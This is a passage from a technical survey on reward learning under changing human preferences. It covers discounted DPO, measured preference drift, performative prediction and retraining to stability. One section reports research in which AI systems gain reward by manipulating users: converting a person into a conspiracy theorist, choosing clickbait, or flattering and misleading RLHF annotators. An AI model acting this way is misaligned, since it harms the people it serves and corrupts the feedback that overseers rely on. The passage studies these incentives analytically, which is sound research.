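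$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

and show that the expected reward falls short of the best achievable at time $T$ by at most the order of $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. Halving this bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons if the budget stays fixed.

But the budget can grow with $n$. The number of comparisons per step is roughly constant, so a larger $n$ means a longer history. If preferences drift at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound stops shrinking. This limitation comes from the data rather than the proof, because labels from ten years ago reveal little about present preferences that have been changing ever since.

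### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on a synthetic problem with eight features, in which the true parameter stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated for 33, and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted current preferences much better than standard training. A sliding window that dropped old labels did about as well in the end but needed more training steps. The formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.94$ for this problem's total drift of about 3.1, but NS-DPO's final accuracy was similar for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9, so a developer may not need to know the drift budget precisely.

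They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They simulated gradual drift using survey answers on global issues, shifting the preferences over 100 steps from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for standard methods. Adding the time step to the prompt did not help much.

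For sudden drift, Son and colleagues labelled the early comparisons with one reward model and the later ones with another. NS-DPO beat standard training by up to 20 percentage points when the change came late and the two reward models disagreed on more than 70% of comparisons. With less disagreement, the two methods did about equally well. In a similar experiment on helpfulness and safety, they calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a developer would rarely know. These experiments show that discounting works when the change is large and its date is known, but not that human preferences change enough to make discounting worthwhile.

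Some later work adds other kinds of data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, under its model, adding response times to binary choices makes it possible to identify reward parameters that the choices alone leave undetermined. The reward model can then adapt to preferences unseen in training. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that immediate judgments can mislead when the consequences of an answer appear only later, and calls for collecting judgments from the same people over time.

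### Evidence that people's preferences change

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for his RLHF course, asserts that preferences drift during and after labelling, but does not estimate by how much. The most direct measurements come from *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, over as long as two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

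On average, people departed from their own most frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often on harder comparisons. This alone is not evidence of drift, because someone with stable preferences who chooses patient A with probability 0.9 will give the other answer about 10% of the time. The 6–20% figure also combines repeats within a session with repeats between sessions, and different answers given minutes apart can hardly reflect a lasting change of mind.

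Better evidence comes from models that Keswani and colleagues fitted to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the rank correlation was only −0.12. Each person contributes several pairs of sessions, so the reported significance may be too high. Even if each person counted only once, the correlation would be about 2.4 standard errors from zero. In three of four tests, prediction errors for the 153 people with the least consistent answers and models also grew with the number of questions since training.

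The study gives fairly good evidence that some people's choices changed over days, but weak evidence that the typical change was large. It does not show why the choices changed. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, which could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired. A developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical medical decisions, so the result may not carry over to annotators who compare a chatbot's answers over several months.

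### Preferences that the trained model changes

In all these cases, preferences would have changed in the same way even if the developer had never released a model. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems that affect the preferences they serve. They extend the standard model of sequential decisions by giving the person a cognitive state. This state determines how the person evaluates each action, and the system's actions can change it.

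In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives exposure to conspiracy theories a reward of −100. Once exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives further exposure +100. If a system maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations at each moment, exposing him loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later step, so the system will convert him whenever it plans over more than two steps.

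Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets a higher reward immediately and reduces the user's trust only later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF has a related problem, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads them can therefore earn a higher reward than a better one. Carroll and colleagues use constructed examples and don't estimate how strongly real assistants change people's preferences.

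If a released model influences people's preferences, the labels a reward learner receives before and after release are not exchangeable, because they have different distributions. Suppose that A wins 55% of comparisons before release, and consider two populations that might have produced these labels. In one, people grow used to what the model gives them: they choose A 70% of the time after using a model that favours A, and 40% of the time after using one that favours B. In the other, they grow bored with it, and the two figures are reversed. If the developer releases a model that favours A, A's share of comparisons rises to 70% in the first population and falls to 40% in the second.

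More labels from before release cannot solve this problem, because the two populations give identical data at that stage. The developer would still be unable to tell whether A's share will rise to 70% or fall to 40%. Discounting old labels doesn't help either, since all the labels predate the release. The problem also differs from letting a model choose which pairs to compare, where the martingale argument works because the choice doesn't change how people judge any given pair. The developer needs labels from people who have used the model, preferably with different versions assigned to users at random.

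### Retraining until the model is stable

A natural reply is to keep retraining. The developer releases a model, collects new labels, fits the reward again, and continues until nothing changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this procedure for any predictor that affects the data it later meets. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data after the release of a model with parameter $\theta$. A parameter is *performatively stable* if it minimizes the expected loss on the data that it produces:

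$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\; E_{Z \sim \mathcal D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}[\ell_\theta(Z)].$$

Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model.

One of their examples, reduced to a single pair of responses, shows how retraining can converge. If the model predicts that A wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta$, people choose A with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu + s\theta$, where $s$ is the strength of the feedback. Let $\mu = 0.05$ and $s = 0.3$. Without any influence, A wins 55% of the time. Successive rounds of retraining raise this to 56.5% and then 56.95%, and the predictions converge to $\tfrac12 + \mu/(1-s)$, or about 57.1%.

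Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some amount $c$ in every direction. Its gradient must be smooth, changing by at most $b$ times any change in the parameter or the data. And the distribution must respond weakly, moving by at most $s$ times the change in the parameter. (They measure this movement by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.) Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most

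$$\frac{s\,b}{c},$$

because changing the model by some amount moves the data by at most $s$ times as much, and this moves the next minimizer by at most $b/c$ times that. If the product is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable point. Perdomo and colleagues also give counterexamples in which retraining fails to converge when any one of the conditions does not hold.

Reward learning often violates these conditions. The Bradley–Terry loss of a single comparison varies only along its feature difference, so it is not strongly convex unless the developer penalizes the size of the parameter. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the language model trained on it. They conclude that the condition on the response generally fails in iterated RLHF, and that the theorem does not guarantee convergence there. *Performative Prediction with Neural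 Networks* (2023) proves convergence without requiring a convex loss, but it makes a different assumption about how the data respond.

Suppose people grow bored with whichever response the model favours, and react only to which response that is, not to how strongly the model favours it. After a model that favours A, they choose A 40% of the time, so retraining gives a model that favours B. They then choose A 70% of the time, so the next model favours A again. The models alternate forever, and neither is stable under retraining.

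Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the developer randomize over several models. They require a *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the developer picks uniformly at random from the models that such an algorithm produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, whatever the population's response. For the bored population, a stable mixture would use a model that very slightly favours A two-thirds of the time and one that very slightly favours B the rest of the time. A then wins

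$$\tfrac23 \times 0.4 + \tfrac13 \times 0.7 = 0.5$$

of comparisons, and no fixed model fits the pooled labels noticeably better.

Farina and Perdomo show that, for log-losses such as Bradley–Terry, the remaining instability shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. Each round requires releasing a model, which usually costs far more than collecting data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives algorithms that need exponentially fewer releases. Repeated retraining also makes error bars harder to compute because uncertainty passes through the feedback loop, as *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) stresses. In the example with linear feedback, an error in one round shifts the labels in the next, which multiplies the long-run standard error by $1/\sqrt{1-s^2}$. This adds 5% to the standard error when $s = 0.3$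 and more than doubles it when $s = 0.9$.

### Whose preferences count

A stable model predicts the preferences it helped to create, and there may be more than one such model. In the population that grows used to what it gets, a model that favours A leads people to choose A 70% of the time, so retraining gives a reward gap of +0.85 and the model still favours A. If the developer had started with a model that favours B, people would choose A 40% of the time, and the gap would settle at −0.41. Both models are stable and each fits the labels collected under it, so which one the developer ends up with depends on the first release.

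Low loss after release can result from a model's influence on people, so it is not necessarily a sign that the model serves them well. In the example with $\mu = 0.05$ and $s = 0.3$, the model with the lowest expected squared error on the data it produces predicts that A wins 62.5% of the time, although A then wins only 58.75%. This prediction is too high, but it has a lower expected error than an accurate one because it makes people more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

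Bob's case also has two stable outcomes. If the developer learns a reward from him in his natural state, the system leaves him alone and he continues to want that. If the developer learns it after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories and he continues to approve. Carroll and colleagues note that periodic retraining may not get him out of this second outcome, because he would express the same preference again.

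They compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Serving people's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, and it can also make people unhappy. In one example, Bob's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. Serving final preferences leaves the system free to change them. A more cautious rule lets the system act only in ways that are at least as good as having no system, judged by every preference the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, the system can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing.

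Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same influence can seem desirable when the story changes but the mathematics does not. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with piano lessons, which a child dislikes at first and later values, many people would side with the later preference. The rewards, and therefore the labels, could be identical in the two stories, so the developer cannot determine from any dataset of comparisons which preference to serve.
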